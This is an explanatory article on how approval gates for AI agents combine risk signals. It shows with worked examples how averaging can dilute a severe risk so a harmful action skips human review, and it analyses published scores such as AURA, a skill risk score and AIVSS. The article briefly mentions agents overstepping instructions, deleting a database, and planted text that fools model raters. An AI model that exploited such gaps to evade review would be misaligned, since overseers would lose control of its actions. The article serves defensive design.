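# Averaging or worst case: combining risk signals to decide when an AI agent needs approval

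## How does a risk score decide whether an AI agent may act?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it act outside the conversation, for example by searching a mailbox, editing a file, running a command on a server or paying an invoice. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names the tool and fills in the details, and the software around the model carries it out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the tool call as the natural point of control. Until then the agent's plan is only text. A check at that point also covers each action separately, whereas an access token issued at the start of a session covers everything the agent may later do with it.

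Companies that run agents often add a gate, a check that lets an action run, blocks it or sends it for review. Escalation means passing a proposed action to a person or a higher authority for a decision. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 15 production systems, five academic papers and four plugins with some form of approval while the agent is running. The hard part is choosing what to escalate. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes the two extremes of sending every action to a person, which produces rubber-stamp approvals, and sending none, which leaves the agent without limits. A risk score is one way to choose which actions to send.

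### One email, step by step

Suppose a firm's agent is preparing the yearly accounts and proposes to email a spreadsheet of customer payments to an address outside the firm. The gate holds the tool call while several checkers assess it. One looks up the tool and records that sending an email can't be undone. Another searches the attachment for names and card numbers. A third compares the recipient's address with the firm's own domains, and a fourth finds that the agent has never written to this address before. A language model compares the user's request with the proposed email and rates the danger. Each result is a risk signal, a rating of the proposed action in one respect.

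An aggregation rule, which is a formula or procedure, then combines the risk signals into one score or decision. Suppose it returns 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The firm has set two thresholds, the values at which the gate changes its decision. The gate lets an action run below 0.4, sends it to a person from 0.4 up to 0.8, and blocks it at 0.8 or above. The email therefore waits for a person to review it. A different aggregation rule might have given 0.35 for the same signals, and the spreadsheet would have gone out without review.

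These numbers are only an illustration, but published gates have a similar structure. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for agents, scores each proposed action before it executes and returns pass, hold or block. Hold covers both weak evidence and risk accumulated over earlier steps. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) adds outcomes such as narrowing the agent's permissions, changing the details of the call, and rolling back an effect that has already happened.

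Many actions never get a risk score. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate in which deny rules first block some actions unconditionally, allow rules then pass the low-risk ones, and a person reviews the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can use a model in place of that person. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder run immediately, while shell commands, web requests and most other calls go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced this arrangement as the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from August 2026.

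### Actions, agents and flaws

The email is a single action, and its score is used only to decide whether that call may run now. Published systems also score two other kinds of object, and "risk" means something different for each.

A risk score can rate the agent itself or a skill installed in it. A skill is a bundle of written instructions, often with scripts, that equips an agent for a task. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) rates a whole agent as low, medium or high on twelve dimensions to place it in a risk tier. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rate each skill on five counts and turns the ratings into a score from 0 to 10. A middling score marks the skill as suspicious and a candidate for a test run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where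 its behavior can be observed. Such scores help to decide how closely to supervise an agent or whether to install a skill. They cannot settle whether an agent may email out a payment spreadsheet, since the same agent may send harmless emails all day. *AURA* (2025) can assess both an agent and its actions by scoring each action in its context and building the agent's risk profile from the results.

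The other object is a software vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. These flaws are commonly rated with CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Hossain and colleagues explain that CVSS version 4.0 starts from eleven base metrics, which include how an attacker can reach the flaw, what privileges the attack requires, and how far it damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system. The security organization OWASP builds on CVSS in AIVSS, which adds ten factors for the ways an agent can amplify a flaw. Such a score helps a security team decide what to repair first. But a severe flaw may be in a tool that the agent never calls, and an agent can still deliver the wrong spreadsheet when its tool has no flaw. All three objects raise the same arithmetic problem of combining several ratings into one result.

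### Where the signals come from

Surapani and colleagues want a scorer to weigh the action, the resource it touches, the context, the chain of delegation from the human to the agent, and the agent's behavior. A gate gets this information in several ways.

The simplest risk score is a fixed label on the tool. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's supplier attach four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes destroy anything, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside parties. The standard assumes the worst for any missing hint, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. But a dishonest supplier can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. Someone other than the supplier can also do the labeling. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) sorts tools into low, medium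 and high risk by whether their effects are reversible, visible to outsiders, or a transfer of value. A borderline tool gets the higher label because one extra check is better than the risk of exposing a capability that nobody authorized.

Fixed risk labels don't account for the circumstances of an action. AWS lists the frequency of requests, the time of day, the source location and recent anomalies as signals to add. Anthropic's classifier checks whether code is going to a public or a private repository, because the same upload is routine in one case and a leak in the other. What the agent did earlier in the session can matter as much. Tallam gives the example of an agent that may normally send data to outsiders but should lose that permission once it has read something confidential. The programmer Simon Willison, cited on the Model Context Protocol blog, points out that data theft becomes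 possible when one agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a channel to the outside, a combination that rating each tool separately would miss.

Anomaly detectors compare an agent's conduct with its past behavior and flag departures, such as an odd sequence of tools or an unusual volume of data. Because they measure unfamiliarity, they can flag a harmless first email to a newly hired accountant and miss a data leak that recurs every Friday.

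A language model can read the request and judge whether the action fits it, which the other checkers can hardly do. *AgentTrust* (2026) has a model rate an action for data exposure, system impact, credential risk and scope creep, each from "none" to "critical", and for reversibility, from "easy" to "impossible". The model must also give an overall risk level and a verdict in the same reply. The prompt supplies no formula for turning the five ratings into a verdict, so the model combines them itself, and nobody can tell which rule it applied.

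These signals have no common unit. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a keyword check gives one of four levels, a pattern search gives a personal-data score from 0 to 1, a comparison of addresses gives a yes or no, and a language model gives its own score. Even two scores on the same 0-to-1 scale may mean different things. A personal-data score of 0.5 reflects what the pattern search matched in the text, not an even chance of harm. Someone has to compare a score with actual outcomes before it can be read as a probability. *NEXUS* (2026) does this for a learned risk score, and a standard correction cut the average gap between predicted and observed rates of unsafe cases to less than a sixth of its original size. The cases came from a synthetic benchmark of 428, so the correction may not carry over to live traffic.

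Risk signals for the same skill can differ widely. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from one public registry. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had a flag from only one scanner. One scanner looks for known malware in bundled files, another for dangerous patterns in code and text, and the third for risky instructions and excessive permissions. The malware scanner flagged 72.8% of the skills that the registry had judged malicious. The third scanner flagged only 6.8% of those, but 75.3% of the skills judged merely suspicious. The registry's verdicts came from a language model that was given the scanners' output, so these figures cannot establish which scanner was right. They do show that the scanners measure different things, and Koc and colleagues warn that combining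 them into one number erases the most useful structure in the data.

### Fixed rules first, models second

AWS ranks the signals because some are more reliable than others. Deterministic logic, meaning fixed rules that give the same answer to the same input, should be authoritative. A language model's rating is an optional input, and the fixed rules check it again. This is because a model that reads the same web page or email as the agent can fall for the same planted text, which an attacker can use to get the attack rated as low-risk. As a baseline, AWS lets read-only operations run autonomously, asks for one reviewer on low-risk changes, and wants stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. A companion page, AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts actions by impact and reversibility into those that run freely, those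 that run while an operator is notified, and those that wait for approval. Surapani and colleagues similarly say that a ban on sending personal data to an outside domain without approval should hold at any score, and that the score should only decide how much extra scrutiny a permitted action gets.

The case against letting a model make the final decision is strong where attackers can plant text, but fixed rules can also misjudge risk. The keyword check of Pan and colleagues lists "send" and "email" among its danger words and rates any call with two matches as critical, the top level. Under that rule, a call to a tool named "send_email" is critical whether it sends a lunch invitation to a colleague or card numbers to a stranger (this example is worked out from the published rule, not reported in the paper). Their system also uses a model's rating, which could help distinguish the two.

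Anthropic departs from the AWS ranking by letting a model decide the cases its rules have not already settled. To protect against planted text, it removes tool call results and the agent's own commentary from what the classifier reads. This partly answers AWS's objection, which concerns a model exposed to untrusted content. But a model still makes the decision, and Anthropic has published how often it is wrong.

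### Two errors and one threshold

A gate makes a miss when it lets a harmful action through, and a needless escalation when it sends a harmless action for review. Anthropic tracks two similar errors by measuring the share of dangerous actions that its classifier lets through and the share of benign actions that it blocks. A blocked action usually goes back to the agent, which tries another way, and a person is consulted after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session.

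The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err toward blocking, stopped 8.5% of benign actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. A slower stage then reasons about the actions the filter flagged. With both stages running, needless blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. Fifty-two cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, but the second stage can't reduce misses because it can only release actions that the filter flagged. Misses also rose on 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft, from 1.8% to 5.7%.

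Moving a threshold involves the same kind of trade-off. Suppose an invented batch of 1,000 actions includes ten harmful ones. With the review threshold at 0.7, the gate escalates six harmful actions and 20 harmless ones, so about one in four escalated actions is harmful. At 0.4, it escalates nine harmful actions and 150 harmless ones, or about one in eighteen. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a miss does and how carefully people review a longer queue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see.

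If some harmless actions score higher than some harmful ones, no threshold can stop every harmful action and let every harmless one through. How actions rank depends on both the signals and the rule for combining them. If the rule scores the payment spreadsheet below a dozen harmless file edits, any threshold low enough to stop the spreadsheet will also stop the edits. AWS tells builders to combine fixed properties of an operation with signals about the request, but gives no formula. Averaging would let a low rating for disruption offset a high one for privacy, while using only the worst rating would not.

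## What do averaging, adding and taking the worst do to the same signals?

An accounting agent might propose three actions, each with risk signals from 0 to 1 for privacy, financial and operational harm. Action A emails customers' payment records to an outside address, and its signals are 0.95, 0.10 and 0.15. Action B changes the settings of a live billing system, and all three of its signals are 0.55. Action C shares a list of staff addresses with a contractor, and its signals are 0.65 for privacy and 0.05 for the other two. The gate escalates any action whose combined score reaches a threshold of 0.6 and lets the rest run. The signals are invented, and the scores below come from applying standard formulas to them.

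### Averages and weights

A weighted average multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. For signals s₁, s₂ and s₃ the score is

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃, where w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1.

With three equal weights, A scores (0.95 + 0.10 + 0.15) ÷ 3 = 0.40, and the payment records go out without review. B scores 0.55 and C scores 0.25, so they run too. A's result is an example of dilution, in which mild signals offset a severe one and pull the combined score below the threshold. Lowering the threshold is a poor fix because B averages more than A, so any threshold low enough to stop A will also stop B, along with every action that rates 0.40 on all three signals.

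A larger weight could let privacy stop an action by itself, but at a threshold of 0.6, no choice of weights can do this for more than one signal. When every other signal is zero, the weighted average equals the remaining signal's weight times its rating. Ratings can't exceed 1, so that signal can trigger the gate only if its weight is at least as large as the threshold. Since the weights sum to 1, two signals can't both have a weight of 0.6 or more.

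More generally, the number of signals with this power can't exceed 1 divided by the threshold. The limit is two signals at a threshold of 0.4 and three at 0.3. A gate with ten signals can give all of them this power only if it escalates everything that scores 0.1 or more.

Other signals are seldom exactly zero, so they raise the score a little. With a weight of 0.6 for privacy and 0.2 for each of the other two signals, A scores 0.62 and goes to a person. But the extra weight for privacy came from the other two signals, so a severe financial risk is now easier to miss. A large payment to an unknown account has A's first two ratings swapped, with 0.10 for privacy and 0.95 for financial harm. Its score falls from 0.40 with equal weights to 0.28 with the new ones.

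*AURA* combines its ratings with a weighted sum but also computes their variance, which picks out actions with a low average and one or two dominant risks. A would stand out on that measure, while B, with three identical ratings, has a variance of zero. The variance helps only if the gate or a person acts on it. Averaging can also hide severe risks in scores for whole agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. Averaging safety with other qualities would obscure that harm.

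### Taking the worst signal

A worst-case rule judges an action only by its highest risk signal, max(s₁, s₂, s₃). A scores 0.95 and C scores 0.65, so both go to a person, while B scores 0.55 and runs. Any signal can now send an action to a person on its own, which at most one signal could do under the average. The ranking also changes, from B, A, C under the average to A, C, B under the maximum.

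A single threshold for every signal takes for granted that 0.6 is equally serious for privacy and for money. That is doubtful when the signals come from checkers with no common unit. A designer can instead give each signal its own limit and escalate an action when any signal reaches its limit. This is still a maximum, applied to ratios. A signal reaches its limit exactly when the signal divided by the limit is at least 1, so the gate only has to test whether the largest of these ratios reaches 1:

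max(s₁/L₁, s₂/L₂, s₃/L₃) ≥ 1.

Suppose the limits are 0.7 for privacy, 0.5 for financial harm and 0.8 for operational harm. A's largest ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.7, or 1.36, so it goes to a person. B's is 0.55 ÷ 0.5, or 1.10, for financial harm, so it also goes to a person. C's is 0.93, so it runs. This rule and the plain maximum both use only the worst signal, but they give opposite decisions on B and C, so setting the limits is as much a decision about risk as choosing the formula.

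A maximum can have weights too. *Aggregation functions* (Grabisch, Marichal and colleagues, 2011), part of a survey of such formulas, describes a weighted maximum that caps each signal at its weight and then takes the highest result. A financial signal with a weight of 0.5 could never reach a threshold of 0.6, even for a payment that emptied the firm's account. The largest weight must equal 1, but the weights need not sum to 1, so a designer can set them all to 1 and leave every signal uncapped.

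Moving a set of weights from an average to a maximum changes what the weights mean. Marichal, Grabisch and colleagues make this point about weights in general in *Behavioral analysis of aggregation functions*. They add that the plain average and the maximum both treat all inputs as equally important but behave extremely differently. A policy that "privacy, money and operations count equally" is compatible with either rule.

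The power mean lies between the two. It raises each signal to a power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root to return to the original scale:

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + s₃ᵖ) ÷ 3)^(1/p).

Grabisch, Marichal and colleagues (2010), in *Aggregation Functions. Means*, call it the root-mean-power. With an exponent of 1 it is the ordinary average, and as the exponent grows it approaches the maximum, because large signals make up a growing share of the total. A's privacy rating is 79% of the sum of its three signals but 97% of the sum of their squares. At an exponent of 2, A scores 0.56 and still runs, but at 3 it scores 0.66 and goes to a person. The switch happens at an exponent of about 2.35.

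C doesn't reach 0.6 until the exponent is about 14. B stays at 0.55 at every exponent, since any average of identical values is that value. This makes the exponent hard to reason about. A team that picks 3 has decided, perhaps without noticing, that a lone privacy rating must reach about 0.87 before a person sees the action.

The name a system gives its method doesn't reliably show which of these rules it uses. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a tool for presenting safety tests of AI models, offers both mean and worst-case aggregation of the same results. Its worst case takes the lowest safety score for each test item, then averages those scores over a group of items. One disastrous item in a large group can therefore still have little effect on the result.

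### Adding the signals up

B went through under the average, the power mean and the shared-threshold maximum, and no adjustment of weights or exponents would have stopped it. Grabisch and colleagues call such rules internal because the result always lies between the lowest and highest signals. If every signal is 0.55, an internal rule returns 0.55. Only a rule whose result can exceed the highest signal can rate three moderate risks together as more serious than any one of them.

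The plain sum, s₁ + s₂ + s₃, is 1.20 for A, 1.65 for B and 0.75 for C, so all three go to a person. It would also escalate an action that scores only 0.2 on each signal. Raising the threshold brings back the earlier problem, because the sum of three signals is three times their average. A threshold of 1.8 on the sum gives the same decisions as a threshold of 0.6 on the equal-weight average, so A again runs without approval.

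A sum also grows with the number of items in it. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes how a score that adds up an agent's tools can make a program look dangerous because it connects to dozens of harmless services, even if it only reads and indexes data.

The probabilistic sum avoids scores above 1. It treats each signal as the probability of its harm and calculates the chance that at least one of the harms occurs. For A, the chance of no privacy harm is 0.05, of no financial harm 0.90, and of no operational harm 0.85. If the harms are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance of escaping all three is 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 0.04. The chance of at least one harm is the remainder, 0.96. In general the score is

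1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃),

often written 1 − ∏(1 − s), where ∏ means the product over all signals. B scores 0.91 and C scores 0.68, so the gate escalates all three actions.

Risk assessors reached the same formula by a similar route. An appendix to the US National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) derives the chance that a mixture of toxic substances causes at least one of several diseases, assuming that the diseases arise independently. The appendix notes that for very small probabilities the answer is close to the plain sum. Probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, for example, give 0.059 by the formula and 0.06 by addition. The two results differ more when the probabilities are large, and B's sum of 1.65 can't be a probability because it is greater than 1.

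The gate's score of 0.91 for B depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose B's three harms could only happen together, because one faulty setting would expose customers' data, charge them wrongly and halt the billing system. The chance of at least one harm would then be 0.55, so 0.91 would be far too high. Counting the same evidence twice also inflates the score. If two privacy checkers each give a rating of 0.4 because of the same suspicious word, the combined score is 0.64, which is enough to escalate the action on the basis of one weak suspicion.

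Independence can be tested where records exist. A study for the National Research Council looked for links between types of tumor in untreated laboratory animals. It found small but statistically significant correlations in four of 20 comparisons in rats and in none of 12 comparisons in mice.

The formula also appears where the inputs are not probabilities. *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US standards institute NIST, uses it to combine a software flaw's impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The formula lets several impacts add up without passing 1, but the result is not a probability. The same is true of the result when a gate applies the formula to unadjusted checker scores.

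| Rule | A (0.95, 0.10, 0.15) | B (0.55, 0.55, 0.55) | C (0.65, 0.05, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0.40, runs | 0.55, runs | 0.25, runs |
| Power mean, exponent 2 | 0.56, runs | 0.55, runs | 0.38, runs |
| Power mean, exponent 3 | 0.66, review | 0.55, runs | 0.45, runs |
| Maximum | 0.95, review | 0.55, runs | 0.65, review |
| Own limits of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8 (review at 1) | 1.36, review | 1.10, review | 0.93, runs |
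| Sum | 1.20, review | 1.65, review | 0.75, review |
| Probabilistic sum | 0.96, review | 0.91, review | 0.68, review |

### Adding a signal that does not apply

Teams add checkers over time, and many checkers are irrelevant to most actions. Suppose the accounting agent's gate gains a fourth signal for physical injury, which is zero for every email the agent sends. A's equal-weight average drops from 0.40 to 0.30, even though the email is as dangerous as before. Adding seven such signals to the original three would lower the average to 0.12.

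Adding a signal of zero leaves the maximum at 0.95 and the sum at 1.20. The probabilistic sum also stays at 0.96, because the new signal only multiplies the product by 1. Grabisch and colleagues call a value a neutral element if leaving it out doesn't change the result. Zero is a neutral element for all three rules, but not for the power mean, which divides by the number of signals. At an exponent of 3, one irrelevant zero lowers A from 0.66 to just under 0.60, so the payment records are sent without approval.

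A designer can avoid this by averaging only the signals that apply to an action. Someone then has to decide which signals apply. The software also has to distinguish a zero that means "checked and found harmless" from one that means "not relevant" or "the checker failed", because the formula treats all three the same.

Rules that add have the opposite problem when extra checkers return small numbers instead of zero. Ten checkers that each give every action a background rating of 0.09 produce a probabilistic sum of 0.61, so the gate would escalate every action. A longer list of checks thus makes an averaging gate more lenient and an adding gate stricter, even if the threshold stays the same.

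### Eclipsing and ambiguity

Designers of pollution indices named these faults decades ago. An air quality index turns the concentration of each pollutant into a sub-index and then combines the sub-indices, much as a gate combines risk signals. The Central Pollution Control Board's *National Air Quality Index* (2014), which proposed an index for India, illustrates the faults with two pollutants and a legal standard at 100. Sub-indices of 120 and 60 average 90, so the air appears to meet the standard although one pollutant breaks it. Index designers call this dilution "eclipsing". Adding can cause a false alarm, which they call "ambiguity". Two sub-indices of 70 add up to 140, so the air appears to break the standard although both pollutants are within it.

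Indices with these faults have been in official use. Green's 1966 index, which the board reviews, was meant mainly to trigger control measures during pollution episodes, so it closely resembles an approval gate. It averages a sub-index for sulfur dioxide with one for haze. Sulfur dioxide at 0.3 parts per million is at the top of the range that Green labeled potentially hazardous. But with no haze, the average is 25, the top of the range labeled clean and safe (calculated from the published formula; the board's report does not include this result).

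Oak Ridge National Laboratory's 1971 index divides the level of each of five pollutants by its standard, as the own-limits rule does, but adds the ratios instead of taking the largest. Its makers scaled the result to reach 100 when all five pollutants are exactly at their standards. On this scale, one pollutant at three times its standard, with the other four absent, gives about 49.

The US Environmental Protection Agency regularly uses a water quality index to assess proposed regulations. Walsh, who works at the agency, notes that several studies have criticized that index for eclipsing.

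The Indian board chose the maximum because it has neither fault, and because nobody knew enough about the pollutants' joint health effects to justify a formula for adding them. Greater Vancouver's index also takes the maximum, and it reports which pollutant was responsible whenever the value is above 25. A gate can likewise tell the reviewer that privacy caused the escalation, which a single average doesn't reveal. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses the same logic for its top tier, where one high rating is enough to place an agent. But a maximum is less reliable when data on some signals are missing. An earlier Indian index that used the maximum was always dominated by suspended dust and soot, because data on the other pollutants were lacking.

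The board's first reason is stronger than it may look, because any aggregation rule that avoids both faults at the gate's threshold makes the same decisions as the worst-case rule, even if its scores differ. If any signal reaches the threshold, the score must reach it too, or the rule would be eclipsing that signal. If no signal reaches the threshold, the score must stay below it, or the alarm would be ambiguous. The gate therefore escalates an action exactly when its highest signal reaches the threshold, as it would under the worst-case rule.

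Swamee and Tyagi (2000), in *Describing water quality with aggregate index*, present a formula that they say avoids both problems and allows for new variables. It may well separate good rivers from fair ones better than a maximum does. But if it avoids both problems in the strict sense above, it must classify the same rivers as unacceptable as the maximum does.

A yes-or-no test for these faults also doesn't show how large they are. *Using penalty functions to evaluate aggregation models for environmental indices* (2010) proposes measuring them on a continuous scale, along with compensation and rigidity, the index designers' term for the problems caused by adding variables to an index. The size of the fault matters for a gate. The equal-weight average eclipses both A and C, but A's score is 0.55 below its worst signal, while C's is only 0.40 below.

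Swamee and Tyagi object that the maximum doesn't reflect changes in the other components. An action with signals of 0.55, 0.05 and 0.05 has the same maximum as B, so a gate that uses the maximum treats one moderate risk the same as three. An agent might plan a change to the billing system that threatens only customers' privacy, then revise the plan so that it could also misdirect payments and stop the service. The worst-case score would stay at 0.55, while the probabilistic sum would rise from 0.59 to 0.91 and cross the threshold.

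The index designers would call the alarm over B ambiguous, because none of its signals is unacceptable by itself. The Indian board had reason to treat such alarms as errors for air quality, since it measured each pollutant against a standard meant to protect health. The threshold for an agent's approval gate seldom has such a basis. A rule that escalates B catches combined harm that the maximum misses if the three moderate risks can all come true, but it counts one risk three times if the ratings describe the same possible mishap.

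## How can published agent risk scores hide a severe factor?

Published risk scores for agents use longer formulas than the plain average that let the payment records go out, but many still multiply each rating by a weight and add the results. Four of them give enough arithmetic to trace how a severe rating affects the total. *AURA* and a control program for mobile networks both score proposed actions, the Skill Agentic Risk Score rates a skill, and AIVSS rates a flaw in an agent's software. Some of the examples below come from the papers. The others put invented ratings into the published formulas, so they show what a formula allows but are not evidence that a working gate has let such an action through.

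### AURA and the sign-up form

*AURA* rates an action from 0 to 1 on each of several dimensions, such as privacy or reversibility. It does this separately for each context, meaning a circumstance such as an untrusted website or an unverified user. A weighted average over the contexts gives one score per dimension, and a second weighted average over the dimensions gives the total:

100 × (u₁d₁ + u₂d₂ + … + uₙdₙ) ÷ (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ).

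Here d₁ is the first dimension's score and u₁ is its weight. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the total between 0 and 100, so the same thresholds can be used for different tasks. Under the paper's sample thresholds, an action that scores below 30 is approved automatically, one that scores 60 or higher goes to a person, and one that scores in between gets a safeguard chosen to fit its risk.

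Suppose an action scores 1.0 for privacy and 0.1 on each of four other dimensions, all with equal weight. The total is 28 out of 100, which is low enough for the action to run. Privacy contributes 20 of those points, the most it can, because it carries only a fifth of the weight.

The paper's example is milder. An agent that creates accounts on websites is about to submit a user's personal details to an untrusted site. The action scores 0.80 for consent, 0.72 for autonomy and 0.55 for reversibility. The total is 0.58, or 58 on the 100-point scale, two points short of escalation. If the five dimensions in the example have equal weight, consent would have to reach 0.90 to trigger escalation. At 58, the agent pauses, asks the user which email address to use, and requires a one-time code if the user is unverified. The middle band therefore involves the user but not an independent reviewer.

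Averaging over contexts can dilute a severe rating before the dimensions are combined. Suppose the first action has four equally weighted contexts, and the privacy rating is 1.0 only in the one where the website is untrusted. If every other rating is 0.1, the privacy rating averages 0.325 and the total drops from 28 to 14.5, even when the agent is sending private data to an untrusted site.

The choice and weighting of dimensions can also hide a severe factor. *AURA* draws its core dimensions from 11 governance frameworks, where accountability, transparency and fairness are among the most common. It suggests giving these dimensions 50% of the weight, dimensions for the field of use 40%, and dimensions specific to the action 10%. With that split, the maximum rating on every action-specific dimension adds only 10 points. The paper's introduction cites an agent that deleted a company's database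 as a reason for concern. If permanent data loss counted as an action-specific risk, it could add no more than that, although ratings on other dimensions would probably rise as well.

A low total can also persist, because *AURA* stores its assessments and reuses the old score when a new action exactly matches a stored one. Operators can inspect, edit and delete these records.

The paper's main safeguard against dilution is the variance, the weighted average of the squared distances between the ratings and their mean. The paper also defines a concentration measure, which is 200 times the square root of the variance. It runs from 0 to 100 because ratings between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. The action that scored 28 has a variance of 0.13 and a concentration of 72. The web-form case has a variance of 0.07 and a concentration of 53.

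The paper recommends a targeted review of the outliers when the total is low but the variance is high. However, the sample bands approve the same action automatically, and the paper gives no threshold for high variance. The measure also shrinks as mild ratings are added. In the version with four contexts, which has one severe rating and 19 mild ones, the concentration falls from 72 to 39.

Override rules are a more direct remedy. *AURA* lets users attach a safeguard to a condition, and these rules usually take precedence over other safeguards. The paper's examples include blocking uploads or high-value transfers, and escalating an action if its legal risk is medium or its overall risk is high. The escalation rule would catch a legal problem whatever the total score, but it would not catch the severe privacy rating in an action that scored 28. Someone has to write a similar rule for privacy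 and for every other dimension that should be able to stop an action on its own.

### A skill with sensitive data and irreversible actions

The Skill Agentic Risk Score uses five factors. A language model rates each one from 0 to 3 after reading a skill's instructions, code and settings. Hossain and colleagues define the factors as follows.

| Factor | Weight | Rated 0 | Rated 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
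| Instruction fidelity risk (IFR) | 2 | No free text affects what the skill does | User text goes unchecked into its instructions |
| Data gravity (DG) | 1.5 | Public data only | Health records, private keys or payment details |
| Action irreversibility (AI) | 1.5 | Reads without changing anything | Deletes, pays, publishes or sends messages |
| Blast radius (BR) | 2 | Harm stays with the user | Harm reaches other organizations |
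| Chain amplification (CA) | 2 | No more dangerous when combined with other skills | Enables theft or lasting access when combined |

The score is

(2·IFR + 1.5·DG + 1.5·AI + 2·BR + 2·CA) ÷ 2.7.

The weighted ratings can reach 27, so dividing by 2.7 gives a scale from 0 to 10. A score up to 3.9 is "benign", 4.0 to 6.9 is "suspicious", and 7.0 or more is "malicious".

A skill that pays a fixed list of bills from its owner's bank account would handle payment details and make transfers that nobody can reverse, so it would rate 3 for data gravity and 3 for irreversibility. The remaining ratings would be zero if its instructions accept no outside text, its harm stays with the owner, and other skills can't make that harm worse. The score would then be 9 ÷ 2.7, or 3.3, which counts as benign.

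No single factor can lift a skill out of the benign band, which ends at 3.9, because each adds at most 2.2 points. If two of the five factors are at their maximum and the other three are zero, the skill still scores as benign for seven of the ten possible pairs. For example, a skill could be rated benign even though it follows any instruction hidden in a user's text and has access to private keys.

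In these cases, one extra point on any other factor would raise the score to at least 4.07 and change the result from benign to suspicious. A real skill may well get that point, since the 22 harmless skills that Hossain and colleagues used as controls averaged 0.86 for instruction fidelity risk and 1.00 for chain amplification. But the result then depends on whether a language model rates a minor factor as 0 or 1. Only skills that the first stage flags can go on to the sandbox, so nobody watches a skill run if it is rated benign.

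Data and irreversibility get lower weights for two reasons. The first paper argues that these factors make an attack worse but don't provide a way to attack. *SkillVetBench*, a companion paper by Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), adds that they overlap with the impact ratings in CVSS, which the system reports separately. Both reasons make sense for judging whether a skill is malicious, but they are weaker for deciding whether it may act unsupervised. The bill-paying skill may not be malicious and still empty the account because of a mistake in its list.

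The companion paper tests the weights by comparing the published formula with one that weights all five factors equally. The average ratings for skills that poison an agent's memory produce a score of 6.65 with the published weights and 6.59 with equal ones. A tool that controls a Windows desktop scores 8.0 with both. The paper concludes that moderate changes to the weights barely alter the ranking, because the factors tend to rise together in malicious skills. However, both examples are high on most factors, and any average will give such a skill a high score. The bill-paying skill has uneven ratings, and equal weights would raise its score from 3.3 to 4.0, moving it from benign to suspicious.

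Hossain and colleagues treat the score mainly as a signal for ranking and triage, and recommend using the number to rank skills and the band to decide which ones pass. The score is meant to be high only when several factors are high together. In a snapshot of 1,299 evaluations from May 2026, 48 reached high or critical on this score, compared with 164 on CVSS. The system also shows reviewers each of the five ratings. In the companion paper, the final verdict comes from the language model's assessment of all the evidence, not from the bands, so a score of 3.3 doesn't have to lead to a "benign" verdict.

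The authors don't combine their score with CVSS because a single number would hide cases where the two disagree. The same argument applies to the five factors inside their score. The system did flag all 78 known malicious skills in their test. But the test provides less evidence about non-malicious skills that could do severe damage, because the authors chose those 78 for being malicious.

### AIVSS before and after its averaging rule

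CVSS version 4.0, the starting point for AIVSS, bases its scores on a table instead of a weighted average. As Hossain and colleagues explain, its calculator sorts an assessor's answers about a flaw into six groups and gives each group a severity level. The levels form a six-digit code that corresponds to one of the table's 270 scores. Experts set those scores by judging whole combinations of answers. The calculator then lowers the score slightly if the flaw is milder than the worst one with the same code. Final scores run from 0 to 10, with medium starting at 4.0, high at 7.0 and critical at 9.0.

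Version 0.5 of AIVSS, which OWASP published in 2025, averaged this technical severity with a score for the agent:

((CVSS + agent score) ÷ 2) × threat multiplier.

The agent score is the sum of ten factors, including autonomy, tool use and memory. Each factor scores 0 if absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if unrestricted. The threat multiplier reflects how close attackers are to using the flaw, and it defaults to 0.97 when a working method is known.

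If a flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8 and the agent's factors sum to 2, the average is 5.9, which the multiplier lowers to 5.7. The flaw drops from critical to medium because the agent is limited. That rating could be badly wrong if the flaw gives an attacker full control of a server, since the attacker doesn't need the agent to have a memory. Technical severity can contribute no more than 4.85 at the default multiplier, so even a flaw rated 10 reaches high only if the agent factors sum to at least 4.5.

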